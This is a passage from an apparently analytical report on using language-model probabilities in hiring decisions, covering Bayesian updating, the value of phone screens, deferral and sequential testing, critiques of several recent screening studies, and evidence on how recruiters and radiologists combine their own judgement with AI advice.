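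The separate layer can also make mistakes, particularly if it treats repeated answers from one model as independent. Suppose the base rate is 10% and the model rates an applicant "weak", a rating that is 0.6 times as likely for suitable applicants as for unsuitable ones. The odds fall from 1:9 to 0.6:9, a probability of about 6%, and the firm should still invite the applicant. If the firm asks three times and gets the same rating, it learns almost nothing new, but code that multiplies the odds by 0.6 each time lowers the probability to about 2% and rejects the applicant.

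Papamarkou and colleagues suggest raising each likelihood ratio to a power, α, that reflects how much the source adds:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^α.

If the three answers together provide only as much evidence as one, α should be a third for each, which brings the probability back to about 6%. The firm would have to estimate α from past outcomes. It would still have to do so if it asked three different models instead of one, because they may make the same mistakes.

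## When is it worth gathering more evidence before deciding?

So far we have assumed that the firm must accept or reject each applicant on the evidence it already has. It can often gather more evidence first, such as by phoning the applicant, setting a short test or passing the application to a recruiter. Each of these costs money, so the firm needs to know when the extra evidence is worth the cost.

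The value of information is how much one more piece of evidence would lower the expected loss on average, before subtracting its price. Evidence can lower the expected loss only if at least one of its possible results would change the firm's decision.

### What a phone screen is worth

Suppose a phone screen gives the right answer 80% of the time, for suitable and unsuitable applicants alike. The model gives an applicant a 4% chance of being suitable. Without a phone screen, the firm turns the applicant down, with an expected loss of $760. With one, there are two possible results:

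| Result | Probability | Chance of being suitable afterwards | Decision | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 22.4% | 14.3% | Invite | $192 |
| Fail | 77.6% | 1.0% | Turn down | $152 |

Unsuitable applicants who pass the phone screen add $192 to the expected loss (0.96 × 0.20 × $1,000), and suitable applicants who fail it add $152 (0.04 × 0.20 × $19,000). The screen therefore reduces the expected loss from $760 to $344, so it is worth up to $416 to the firm.

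The same phone screen is worth nothing for an applicant with a 50% chance of being suitable, even though suitability is most uncertain at 50%. A pass raises the chance to 80% and a fail lowers it to 20%, but the firm invites the applicant either way.

For an applicant with a chance p of being suitable, the phone screen is worth

$15,400 × p − $200 when p is below 5%, and

$800 − $4,600 × p when p is above 5%,

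or nothing if the formula gives a negative number. The value is highest at the cut-off itself, at $570, and reaches zero at about 1.3% and 17.4%. If a phone screen costs $150, it pays only for applicants between about 2.3% and 14.1%. The firm should turn down anyone below that range and invite anyone above it without phoning.

A less accurate phone screen is worth less. For the applicant at 4%, a screen that is right 70% of the time is worth $244. A screen that is right less than about 56% of the time is worth nothing, because even a pass would leave the applicant below the cut-off. No test could be worth more than $760 for this applicant, since that is the expected loss without one. The firm also has to find out how accurate its phone screens are, which means interviewing some applicants who fail them.

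Phone screens change the best decision for the 1,000 applicants at the start of this report, where the firm did best to interview everyone at a cost of $900,000. The firm should still invite the 225 experienced applicants directly, because each has a 20% chance of being suitable. It should phone the other 775 first, because each has only a 7% chance. The calls cost $116,250. Including the 144 wasted interviews and 11 suitable people missed, the total for this group is $469,250, compared with $720,000 if the firm had invited all 775. The firm's total cost for all 1,000 applicants falls to about $649,000.

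### When to defer

Deferral means passing a case to a person or a further test instead of accepting or rejecting it. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) credits C. K. Chow with formalising in 1970 the trade-off between a classifier's errors and its refusals to answer. In the simplest version of Chow's rule, both kinds of error carry the same loss, and deferral carries a fixed loss and no further risk. If the loss from deferral is a fifth of the loss from an error, the classifier should defer whenever the probability of its more likely answer is below 80%.

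If the firm can gather more evidence, it should compare the expected loss of doing so with the expected losses of inviting and rejecting the applicant. Suppose a thorough review costs $500 and always reaches the right answer. Rejecting the applicant has an expected loss above $500 when p is above 2.6%, and inviting them does when p is below 50%, so the firm should review applicants whose p is between 2.6% and 50%. If the review cost more than $950, the firm should never use it, because the better of inviting and rejecting always has an expected loss of $950 or less.

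A rule based on confidence alone can choose the wrong cases. If the firm phoned applicants only when the model was less than 80% sure either way, it would phone those with an estimated 20% to 80% chance of being suitable, for whom the phone screen in the example is worth nothing. It would not phone applicants at 5%, for whom the screen is worth most, because the model is 95% sure they are unsuitable.

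Real reviewers make mistakes, so the expected loss of deferring has to include the loss from their errors as well as the price. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works this out for a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one. Once the small model has finished its work, it should hand over if its chance of being right is below

q − γ / L,

where q is the larger model's chance of being right, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of an error. If the larger model is right 95% of the time and handing over costs 5% as much as an error, the small model should hand over when it is less than 90% likely to be right. An employer would need a version with two error costs.

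Shaikh proves that the extra cost of using estimated probabilities in such a rule depends on how well calibrated they are, and concludes that improving calibration matters more than designing a cleverer rule. The worst cases are those where the small model is confident and wrong, because it never asks for help. In a test on programming tasks, letting the small model hand over partway through its answer worked better than deciding after it had finished, at equal cost. (The next section covers what a recruiter's judgement adds once a case has been deferred.)

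### Gathering evidence in stages

If the firm can phone an applicant more than once, it also has to decide when to stop. Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test gives a rule for this. After each observation, the tester multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio and stops if the new odds are above an upper limit or below a lower one.

Suppose each phone screen costs $150 and gives independent evidence. A pass multiplies the odds by four, and a fail divides them by four. If an applicant at 4% fails, their probability drops to about 1% and the firm turns them down. If they pass, it rises to about 14.3%, and a single further phone screen is then worth $143, slightly less than its price.

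But the firm should still make the second call. If the applicant fails it, they return to 4%, where another phone screen is worth much more than $150. Counting this option, phoning again lowers the expected cost from $857 to $639. A second pass takes the applicant to 40%, and the firm should then stop and invite them. The best policy is therefore to keep phoning until the applicant has two more passes than fails, or one more fail than passes. For an applicant who starts at 4%, the policies compare as follows:

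| Policy | Expected cost, including phone screens |
|---|---|
| Turn down without phoning | $760 |
| Phone twice, then decide | $612 |
| Phone once, then decide | $494 |
| Phone until the lead is large enough | $445 |

Phoning every applicant twice is worse than phoning once, because most applicants fail the first call and the second call rarely changes the decision. The sequential policy needs about 1.5 calls on average. It misses 24% of suitable applicants, compared with 20% for a single phone screen, but invites only 5% of unsuitable ones, compared with 20%.

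Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, extend Wald's approach to several language models with different prices, delays and accuracies. They prove that when each response provides only weak evidence, the best plan that fixes the number of queries in advance costs four times as much as the best sequential plan. They also prove that when the required error rate is very low, using two models is nearly as good as using more. One model should be especially efficient at confirming the first possible answer and the other at confirming the second, and the system should switch between them as the evidence shifts.

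These savings depend on each answer adding new evidence. If the firm multiplied the odds by four again after a second call that covered the same questions, it would stop too early and be too sure of its decision.

### A CV-screening system that can order phone screens

*Bayesian Orchestration of Multi-LLM Agents for Cost-Aware Sequential Decision-Making* (Amin, 2026) applies these ideas to hiring. Amin's program created 1,000 fictional software engineers and gave each one of four grades: 65% were clear rejects, 25% borderline, 8% worth interviewing and 2% strong hires. It drew each engineer's degree, experience and other details to match the grade, and GPT-4o wrote the CVs. Three recruiters graded 100 of the CVs, and their majority view matched the assigned grade for 89 of them.

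The screening system uses five language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. For each of the four grades, it prompts each model to rate from 0 to 10 how typical the CV would be if the applicant belonged to that grade. It divides the ratings by ten and treats their median as the likelihood of the CV given that grade. It then uses Bayes' theorem to combine the likelihoods with the base rates into a probability for each grade.

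If the models disagree enough, the system estimates the value of a phone screen and orders one if that value is above $150. GPT-4o wrote the notes for these simulated calls, and the models rated them in the same way as the CVs. Otherwise, the system takes the action with the lowest expected cost under this matrix:

| True grade | Cost of rejecting | Cost of phoning | Cost of interviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
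| Clear reject | $0 | $150 | $2,500 |
| Borderline | $5,000 | $150 | $2,500 |
| Worth interviewing | $20,000 | $150 | $0 |
| Strong hire | $40,000 | $150 | $0 |

Amin compared the system with simpler ones, and also removed its parts one at a time:

| Method | Reported cost for 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|
| One model (GPT-4o), interview at 7 out of 10 or above | $856,000 |
| One model, cut-off tuned to 6.2 | $782,000 |
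| Average score of five models, tuned cut-off | $724,000 |
| Majority vote of five models | $698,000 |
| **Full system** | **$562,000** |
| Full system, but with equal base rates for the four grades | $794,000 |
| Full system, but with GPT-4o only | $688,000 |
| Full system, but rating the CV and phone notes together | $665,000 |
| Full system, but never phoning | $641,000 |
| Full system, but phoning everyone | $612,000 |
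| Full system, but ignoring disagreement between models | $587,000 |

By these figures, using the right base rates matters most, followed by using several models. The headline saving of $294,000 is against the single model with an untuned cut-off. The saving falls to $220,000 against the same model with a tuned cut-off, and to $136,000 against the majority vote. Phone screens, which the simpler methods couldn't order, account for $79,000 of that $136,000.

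### Problems with the reported savings

The figures can't all be right. In the matrix, a phone screen costs $150 whatever the applicant's grade, with nothing added for mistakes the firm makes afterwards. If a phone screen always led to the right decision, phoning all 1,000 applicants would cost $150,000, far less than any total in the table. A phone screen would then have the lowest expected loss for every applicant whose grade wasn't already almost certain.

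Elsewhere, Amin treats rejection and interview as the only final actions and adds the $150 to the cost of whichever follows. On that basis, the reported costs of $562,000 for the full system and $612,000 for phoning everyone are too low. The cheaper final action for each of the 250 borderline applicants is an interview, which costs $2,500, so even a system that made no mistakes would cost at least $625,000. Phoning everyone first would raise that to $775,000.

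The matrix leaves out the loss that remains after the phone screen. In the earlier example, phoning an applicant with p = 4% has an expected cost of $494, which is $150 for the screen plus $344 from later mistakes. If the matrix listed only the $150, phoning would look better than rejecting the applicant even at p = 1%.

Other results conflict with the description of the experiment. Amin reports that 142 of the applicants the system phoned were in the "worth interviewing" grade, but only 80 of the 1,000 applicants were in that grade. Amin also reports 78.9% accuracy for the version that never phones anyone. That version could be right for at most 75% of applicants, because Amin counts a phone screen as the only right decision for the 250 borderline ones. Amin gives the largest gap in interview rates between demographic groups as 5.2 percentage points and compares it with a limit attributed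 to New York City's audit law. But in the tables for gender and race, every group's rate under the full system is between 10.7% and 12.9%, a spread of only 2.2 points.

The costs are doubtful as well. Amin first calculates the $40,000 cost of a missed hire by taking an estimate that a bad hire costs 30% of first-year salary and applying it to an engineer who earns $130,000. But that estimate is for the opposite mistake, and the 30% figure has no known primary source. Amin later justifies the same $40,000 as twice the loss from missing an ordinary qualified engineer, because exceptional engineers are rarer and more productive. This second argument does concern missed hires, but it relies on rough assumptions about how much more an exceptional engineer is worth.

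The paper also derives two different cut-offs for an interview. One is 1.75%, from a matrix that counts both a $100,000 gain from interviewing a qualified applicant and a $40,000 loss from rejecting one. The other is 5.9%, from a matrix without the gain. An applicant with a 3% chance of being qualified would get an interview under the 1.75% cut-off but not under the 5.9% one. The published text includes "Wait—that doesn't seem right. Let me recalculate." between the two derivations, so it seems nobody checked it carefully before publication.

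### Typicality is not likelihood

Amin's method would have a weakness even if the arithmetic were right. It divides a typicality rating by ten and uses the result as a likelihood, but that result isn't the probability of seeing this evidence from an applicant of a given grade. Suppose a model rates a CV 8 for suitable applicants and 4 for unsuitable ones. The system treats such CVs as twice as common among suitable applicants, which at a base rate of 10% gives this applicant an 18% chance of being suitable. If past records showed that such CVs were eight times as common among suitable applicants, the right figure would be 47%. If they were equally common in both groups, it would be 10%.

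The scale also limits how much a CV can change the system's estimate. With whole-number ratings above zero, the largest possible likelihood ratio is 10 to 1. Only 2% of applicants are strong hires, so a CV rated 10 for that grade and 1 for all the others would still have only a 17% chance of coming from a strong hire. A median rating of zero, however, rules out a grade whatever later evidence shows. Amin acknowledges that dividing by ten is a heuristic and suggests calibrating the ratings on past cases. Calibration would help, but it requires the outcome data that the method was meant to do without.

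When the old base rate is known, the standard formula can correct a model's direct probabilities for a different one. Amin asks for likelihoods on the grounds that this correction is impossible, but concludes in an appendix that it can be done. Nobody knows what base rate a language model has absorbed from its training text, but a firm can estimate the correction from past outcomes, as described earlier.

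A system can calculate the value of a phone screen from a direct probability if it also has the phone screen's two error rates. The calculation at the start of this section needed only these inputs. The 4% could have come from a language model, a regression or a recruiter, as long as it was accurate.

Amin doesn't use the phone screen's error rates. The system assumes that a phone screen reveals the applicant's true grade 70% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing, so it values the call at 70% of what perfect information would be worth. The 70% comes from a correlation of 0.68 between phone-screen results and later success, which isn't the probability that a call reveals the truth. For an applicant with a 50% chance in the running example, perfect information is worth $500, so the system values the phone screen at $350 and orders it, even though a phone screen that is right 80% of the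 time is worth nothing for that applicant.

### Do deferral systems find the mistakes?

Deferring a decision is useful only when further review is likely to improve it. Two recent studies of hiring software tested deferral rules, and neither found that its rule reliably identified such cases.

In *CreateScore*, Roy (2026) used 200 synthetic CVs for data-science jobs. A small language model decided whether each applicant met each of five criteria, such as five years of experience or knowledge of cloud computing. A separate statistical model, built from Roy's assumptions about how seniority and background relate to skills, estimated how uncertain each decision was. The system passed the most uncertain decisions to a language model about 15 times as large. Roy then compared all the small model's decisions with those the large model made when it assessed every criterion.

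The test set had 61 applicants with five decisions each, for 305 in total. The system passed 68 of these decisions on. The two language models disagreed on 11 of the 68 (16%) and on 46 of the 237 that the system kept (19%). Choosing 68 decisions at random would have caught about 13 disagreements. The uncertainty estimate had an AUC of 0.47 for identifying disagreements, no better than chance.

Passing decisions to the large model did some good, because it corrected all 11 disagreements and introduced only three new ones. The system also used 65% fewer tokens than having the large model assess everything (tokens are the units of text that providers charge for). But choosing at random which decisions to pass on would probably have worked as well. Roy suggests the uncertainty estimate reflected how predictable a criterion was for a type of applicant, not whether the small model had misread a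 particular CV. That explanation is untested, but it fits the design, which gave applicants of the same type the same uncertainty score for a given criterion.

A software fault made the results of an earlier version of the experiment look better. The large model often ran out of space before finishing its answer, and the program then substituted the small model's answer without recording the failure, so the experiment was partly comparing the small model with itself. An employer that tests a deferral system should count failed calls separately. The corrected study still has no human judgements, so it measures agreement with a larger model, not whether either model was right.

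Alsayed tested deferral on 540 synthetic answers to interview questions in software engineering, customer support and operations. Each answer contained good evidence of a skill, evidence of bad practice, or too little evidence to judge. Each came in three wordings. The evaluator could advance the candidate, not advance them, or defer.

Alsayed compared four methods. The first averaged numerical scores and deferred when the average was in the middle. The second classified the evidence for each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient. The third also checked that any passage the evaluator quoted appeared in the answer. The fourth added a stability test, which deferred all three wordings of an answer if they had the same meaning but got different decisions on whether to advance.

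In the final test of 216 answers, the stability test changed 11 decisions to deferrals. Ten of those decisions had agreed with the reference judgements. They came from five sets of answers in which two wordings had led to "advance" and the third to "defer", although the reference was "advance" for all three. A majority rule would have kept all ten. The stability test did better in an earlier validation set, where 11 of the 26 decisions it changed to deferrals had disagreed with the reference.

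Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on what an error and a deferral cost. The table adds up both for the final test, assuming that a deferral costs $150 and always leads to the right decision:

| Method | Deferred | Disagreements with the reference | Total if an error costs $1,000 | Total if an error costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 62 | 3 | $12,300 | $24,300 |
| Evidence classified | 16 | 9 | $11,400 | $47,400 |
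| Evidence and quotations checked | 21 | 8 | $11,150 | $43,150 |
| Stability test added | 32 | 7 | $11,800 | $39,800 |

The simple scores give the lowest total loss when the loss from an error is more than about eight times the loss from a deferral. Below that ratio, one of the two middle methods gives the lowest total. The method with the stability test doesn't give the lowest total at any ratio, although in the validation set it did, only at ratios between about three and four.

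These totals count all errors equally, which an employer shouldn't do. In the final test, the stability test removed one disagreement, a decision to advance a candidate whom the reference did not support. At the screening stage, it would not be worth spending $1,650 on 11 deferrals to avoid one wasted interview costing $1,000. If the next step were a job offer and a wrong acceptance cost $32,000, as in the earlier example, the same deferrals would be well worth the money.

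The reference judgements are also uncertain. AI-assisted annotation produced them, mostly with the same family of models that wrote the answers, and no independent human experts checked them. Some of the ten decisions that agreed with the reference could therefore have been wrong, in which case deferring them would have been right.

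## How should a recruiter's judgement be combined with the model's probability?

In principle, the firm should start from the model's probability, update it with the recruiter's evidence, and apply the costs once, at the end. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 4% chance of being suitable, based on the CV. The recruiter also reads the cover letter, which the model doesn't see, and finds it convincing. If 60% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones write a convincing letter, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds rise from 4:96 to 12:96, a probability of about 11%. The expected loss is now $2,111 for turning the applicant down and $889 for inviting them, so the firm should invite them.

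The ratio of 3 has to hold among applicants with similar inputs to the model. If graduates write better letters and the model uses the degree, the 4% already includes some of the evidence from the letter, so the right ratio is lower than 3.

### Counting the same thing twice

Much of what a recruiter knows about an applicant comes from the same CV the model used. In the wider pool described at the start of this report, where only 2% of applicants are suitable, an applicant with relevant experience has a 4.4% chance of being suitable. Suppose something less favourable in the CV lowers the model's estimate to 3%. The recruiter then notices the experience, which is 2.25 times as common among suitable applicants as among unsuitable ones, and raises the estimate to 6.5%. But the model's 3% already included the effect of the experience, so the firm invites someone it should have turned down, which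 adds $400 to its expected loss.

A recruiter can also count the cost of a missed candidate twice. On seeing the recommendation "turn down", the recruiter may reason that missing a good candidate would be expensive, and invite the applicant anyway. The software has already allowed for that $19,000 cost, because it recommends an interview whenever the probability is 5% or more. If the applicants below the cut-off have a 2% chance of being good on average, inviting them raises the expected loss by an average of $600 each. New evidence about the applicant, by contrast, is a good reason to overrule the software.

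The error is larger if the model was trained to weight missed candidates more heavily than wasted interviews, so that it gives a score of 50% to someone whose true chance is 5%. If a recruiter treats that score as a probability and applies the 5% cut-off to it, the firm will interview anyone with a true chance above about 0.3%, as if a missed candidate were 361 times as bad as a wasted interview.

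### A probability or a recommendation?

A recommendation doesn't show how close the decision was. "Turn down" could mean a model probability of 4% or 0.5%. A convincing letter raises the first figure to 11% and the second to only 1.5%, so the recruiter should invite only the first applicant. A recruiter who sees only the recommendation can't tell them apart. If the rejected applicants are split evenly between the two kinds, their average probability is 2.25%. A convincing letter raises that to about 6.5%, so the recruiter invites both kinds, and inviting each applicant of the weaker kind adds about $700 to the expected loss. A recruiter who sees the probabilities can instead invite anyone with a convincing letter and a model probability of at least 1.7%.

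Philosophers of science disagreed in the 1950s about whether someone who reports on evidence can leave value judgements to others. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people rightly demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

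Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people act on it. In his example, whether a batch of polio vaccine is safe enough to use depends on whether it is meant for children or animals, so the scientist who tests it can't settle both questions with one verdict. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a hypothesis about it.

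Jeffrey's division of labour seems right for the decision about a particular applicant. A vendor can't know how much each customer would lose by missing a good engineer, so it does better to supply a probability. Rudner's point applies to building the model. Someone has to decide whether the records of 1,000 past applicants are enough to rely on a figure of 4%, and that decision depends on how much harm a wrong figure would do.

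### When overruling the software feels risky

A recommendation can also change how bad a mistake is for the recruiter personally. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who suffers an extra loss from a mistake made against the algorithm's advice. The extra loss may come from an audit or a reprimand. It may also be psychological, because people measure gains and losses from the recommended action and tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

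Call the extra loss Δ, and suppose the software recommends turning an applicant down. If the recruiter invites the applicant anyway and the interview is wasted, the recruiter experiences a loss of c_FP + Δ instead of c_FP. The recruiter's personal cut-off becomes

(c_FP + Δ) / (c_FP + Δ + c_FN).

If the embarrassment is as bad for the recruiter as a $2,000 loss, the cut-off rises from 5% to 3,000 / 22,000, or 13.6%, so the applicant with the convincing letter, at 11%, no longer gets an interview. The recruiter has read the evidence correctly and the probability is right, but rejecting the applicant adds about $1,200 to the firm's expected loss.

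The theory also allows for an extra loss when someone ignores advice to accept. In hiring, this loss is probably smaller than the one for ignoring advice to reject, because a recruiter who overrules the software can be blamed for a wasted interview but is hardly ever blamed for a missed candidate.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that increasing Δ never makes people follow the advice less often and never reduces the employer's expected loss. In some settings, any recommendation is worse than none. They cite a 2023 study by Albright, which found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks in bail decisions. They propose giving the distorting recommendation less often, and giving none when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain. The firm's software might recommend rejection only when the model's probability is below 1% and an interview only when it is above 15%, so that the recruiter has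 no advice to go against in the cases between.

One of their examples also supports leaving the losses from errors out of the algorithm's advice. A person and an algorithm each see a different number between 0 and 1, and the risky action is a mistake if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. If the algorithm decided alone, its best cut-off would depend on the losses from the two kinds of error. If it only advises a person who loses nothing extra by disagreeing, its best cut-off is 0.5 whatever those losses are, because the person can account for them afterwards.

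### Managers who overrule a test

The classic evidence on overruling in hiring predates today's language models. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. According to an early draft, the test arrived at 131 locations at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with those that didn't yet. In a version of the draft, testing increased how long new employees stayed by about 15%.

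Managers could still hire against the test's recommendation. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions ended up with worse employees. They should have ended up with better ones if they made exceptions because they knew something useful about an applicant. This is an average result, so some of the exceptions may have been good. The draft also measured quality by how long people stayed, and a manager might reasonably care about other things.

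The managers could still be defended on the grounds that they were applying different costs. Ashesh Rambachan's test addresses this kind of defence by checking whether any cost matrix, combined with accurate beliefs, could explain a person's decisions. The earlier estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes comes from this test.

Suppose a recruiter interviews some applicants referred by employees, and only 3% of them prove suitable. The recruiter also turns down applicants with a career break, and the firm learns from a random sample that 8% of those turned down were suitable. The interviews are justified only if the recruiter's cut-off is 3% or lower, and the rejections only if it is 8% or higher. No pair of error costs can therefore explain both decisions, and the recruiter must be overestimating the referred applicants, underestimating those with career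 breaks, or both.

The reasoning holds even if the recruiter had information that the firm's records lack. If everyone the recruiter interviewed had at least the cut-off probability of being suitable, given all that the recruiter knew, then the share who proved suitable should be at least the cut-off, apart from chance. But the test needs an assumption about which characteristics can affect the costs. If the firm gains more from a suitable referred applicant, perhaps because referred employees stay longer, a lower cut-off for them could be right. Where the outcomes of rejected applicants are only partly known, the test uses the lowest success rate that fits the evidence. A recruiter with inaccurate beliefs can still pass, because some cost matrix may also explain their decisions.

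### Why good advice often fails to help

People with algorithmic advice often do worse than the algorithm alone. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that compared the performance of people alone, an algorithm alone and the two together. The combination did best in only 16. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

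A randomised trial in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a similar result. A judge received an algorithm's risk assessment in some cases and not in others, and Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that the assessments had little effect on the judge's decisions. In 2025, Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues found that the assessments hadn't made decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge.

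The most detailed account of what goes wrong when people combine their judgement with a model's probability comes from an experiment with radiologists. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each patient, the radiologist saw the X-ray alone, or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five experienced specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test.

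The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but made them no more accurate on average. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' unaided estimates was more accurate than the AI alone.

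Someone who used the AI's probabilities correctly could not do worse on average for having seen them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the mistakes, using a formula that in odds is

final odds = (the person's own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio from the AI)^b.

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has d = 1 and b = 1, with a likelihood ratio that covers only what the AI adds to their own evidence. The radiologists' best-fitting values were d = 0.88 and b = 0.26, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. If a recruiter would put an applicant at 10%, and the model's evidence is entirely new to the recruiter and has a likelihood ratio of a quarter, the correct probability is 2.7% and the firm should turn the applicant down. A recruiter who weighted the evidence as the radiologists did would arrive at about 9% and invite the applicant.

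The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, though both came largely from the same X-ray. This mistake can move an estimate in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, a recruiter who has noticed an applicant's experience should start at 4.4% and lower that estimate after seeing the model's 3%. But 3% is above the 2% base rate, so a recruiter who forgets that the model used the same CV treats it as further evidence in the applicant's favour and raises the estimate to 6.5%. By the researchers' estimates, ignoring the overlap pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in those the AI's advice made them less accurate.

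The AI in this experiment dates from 2019, and newer systems would probably be more accurate. Better accuracy would not by itself stop people from underweighting the model's evidence or double-counting evidence that both they and the model used. Results also varied a lot among the radiologists, 48% of whom improved with the AI's help.

### Recent experiments in hiring

People sometimes follow software recommendations very closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five candidates to interview for each of several jobs. Two White candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Some participants saw recommendations that the researchers designed to favour one racial group.

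Without recommendations, participants choosing for high-status jobs favoured White candidates about half the time. They did so 90% of the time when the software recommended only the White candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only the others. When the software's bias was milder, participants' choices followed it almost exactly. Even people who called the recommendations poor changed their choices substantially.

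These results don't contradict the radiology results. The four good candidates were so similar that participants had almost nothing besides the advice to base their choice on, and they could follow it without accepting a worse candidate. The researchers also discarded the choices of anyone who picked the unqualified candidate, whom the software never recommended, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people accept plainly bad advice. Participants had four minutes for each decision, and most were not professional recruiters. Still, the experiment makes it hard to believe that a quick human check will remove a bias from a shortlist of similar candidates.

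Other experiments have used AI to collect evidence and left the decision to a person. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied about 70,000 applications to a recruitment company filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The experiment randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the direct comparison between AI and human interviewers included 53,660 applicants. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to make an offer.

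In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group, although the company's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to produce worse results. The share of all applicants who were still in the job after a month was also 17% higher in the AI group. Among people who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to still be there after a month. That likelihood should have fallen if the AI interviews had simply made recruiters more lenient. The 2026 version of the paper also reports no fall in the productivity of the people hired.

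The AI interviews covered more of the required topics and drew out more of the information that recruiters use. Yet after an AI interview, recruiters gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test. They may have been repeating the radiologists' mistake, but the change could also be sensible, because the AI interviews turned many low scores into medium ones, and scores that differ less are less useful for telling applicants apart. 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical faults. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

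*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied recruiters filling junior technical jobs. All 1,108 candidates in the first experiment had completed an AI interview, and the researchers varied only whether the recruiter saw the report on it. A hiring manager who did not know which recruiter had chosen whom then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. Of those whose recruiters had seen the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. The difference has a standard error of 8.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be anything from about 1 to 34 points.

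Part of the benefit came from checking whether candidates had the skills they claimed. In a second experiment, about 21% of the candidates who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill that they then failed to demonstrate at all. An expert who assessed 60 of the recordings agreed with the AI on 96% of such judgements. The interview gives a recruiter the separate evidence they need, because its results aren't in the CV. Two of the four authors work for micro1, which makes the interviewing system.

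The pass rate among shortlisted candidates measures wasted interviews but not missed candidates. Missed candidates are a serious drawback of the AI interview, because about 75% of the applicants invited to one did not complete it. If the firm in the running example lost 75 of its 100 suitable applicants this way, the loss would cost $1,425,000, more than interviewing all 1,000 applicants. Aka and colleagues suggest that people who drop out are mainly less motivated to find a job, which would reduce the loss. But they also describe an experiment by Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, with roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI would assess cut the number who continued by about 53%, and it particularly deterred women and the most qualified applicants.

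### Dividing the work

The possible arrangements can be compared using the firm's four groups of applicants from earlier: 100 with a 40% chance of being suitable, 200 with 15%, 300 with 8% and 400 with 1.5%. As before, 60% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones write a convincing letter, which only the recruiter can judge. Assume that the letters give new evidence in every group. Leaving out the cost of reading them, the results are:

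| Arrangement | Letters read | Interviews | Suitable applicants missed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | $900,000 |
| Model alone | 0 | 600 | 6 | $620,000 |
| Recruiter sees the probability and weighs it as the radiologists did | 1,000 | 682 | 2 | $630,000 |
| Recruiter sees the probability and combines it correctly | 1,000 | 370 | 16 | $582,000 |
| Model decides 700 cases, recruiter decides the 300 at 8% | 300 | 370 | 16 | $582,000 |

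Without the model, the recruiter invites everyone, because even an applicant with an unconvincing letter has a 5.3% chance. A recruiter who sees the model's probabilities but gives them too little weight does slightly worse than the model alone. A recruiter who combines the evidence correctly saves about $38,000 compared with the model alone. All of that saving comes from the group at 8%, where an unconvincing letter lowers the chance to 4.2%. No letter changes the decision in the other groups, so the firm can get the full saving by having the recruiter read only the 300 letters from the 8% group.

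The recruiter has to know that 8% of those 300 applicants are suitable. A recruiter who assumes the usual 10% will invite all of them and lose the saving.

Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best way to divide cases for one chest condition among the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with the AI's prediction, counting $10 for the radiologist's time. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. Even if it cost far more, radiologists should see only about half of the cases, mostly without the AI's prediction. Many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI's help if people combined the evidence correctly. The radiologists' decisions implied that a missed diagnosis was about twice as bad as a false alarm, so an employer with a 19-to-1 ratio can't copy this division directly.

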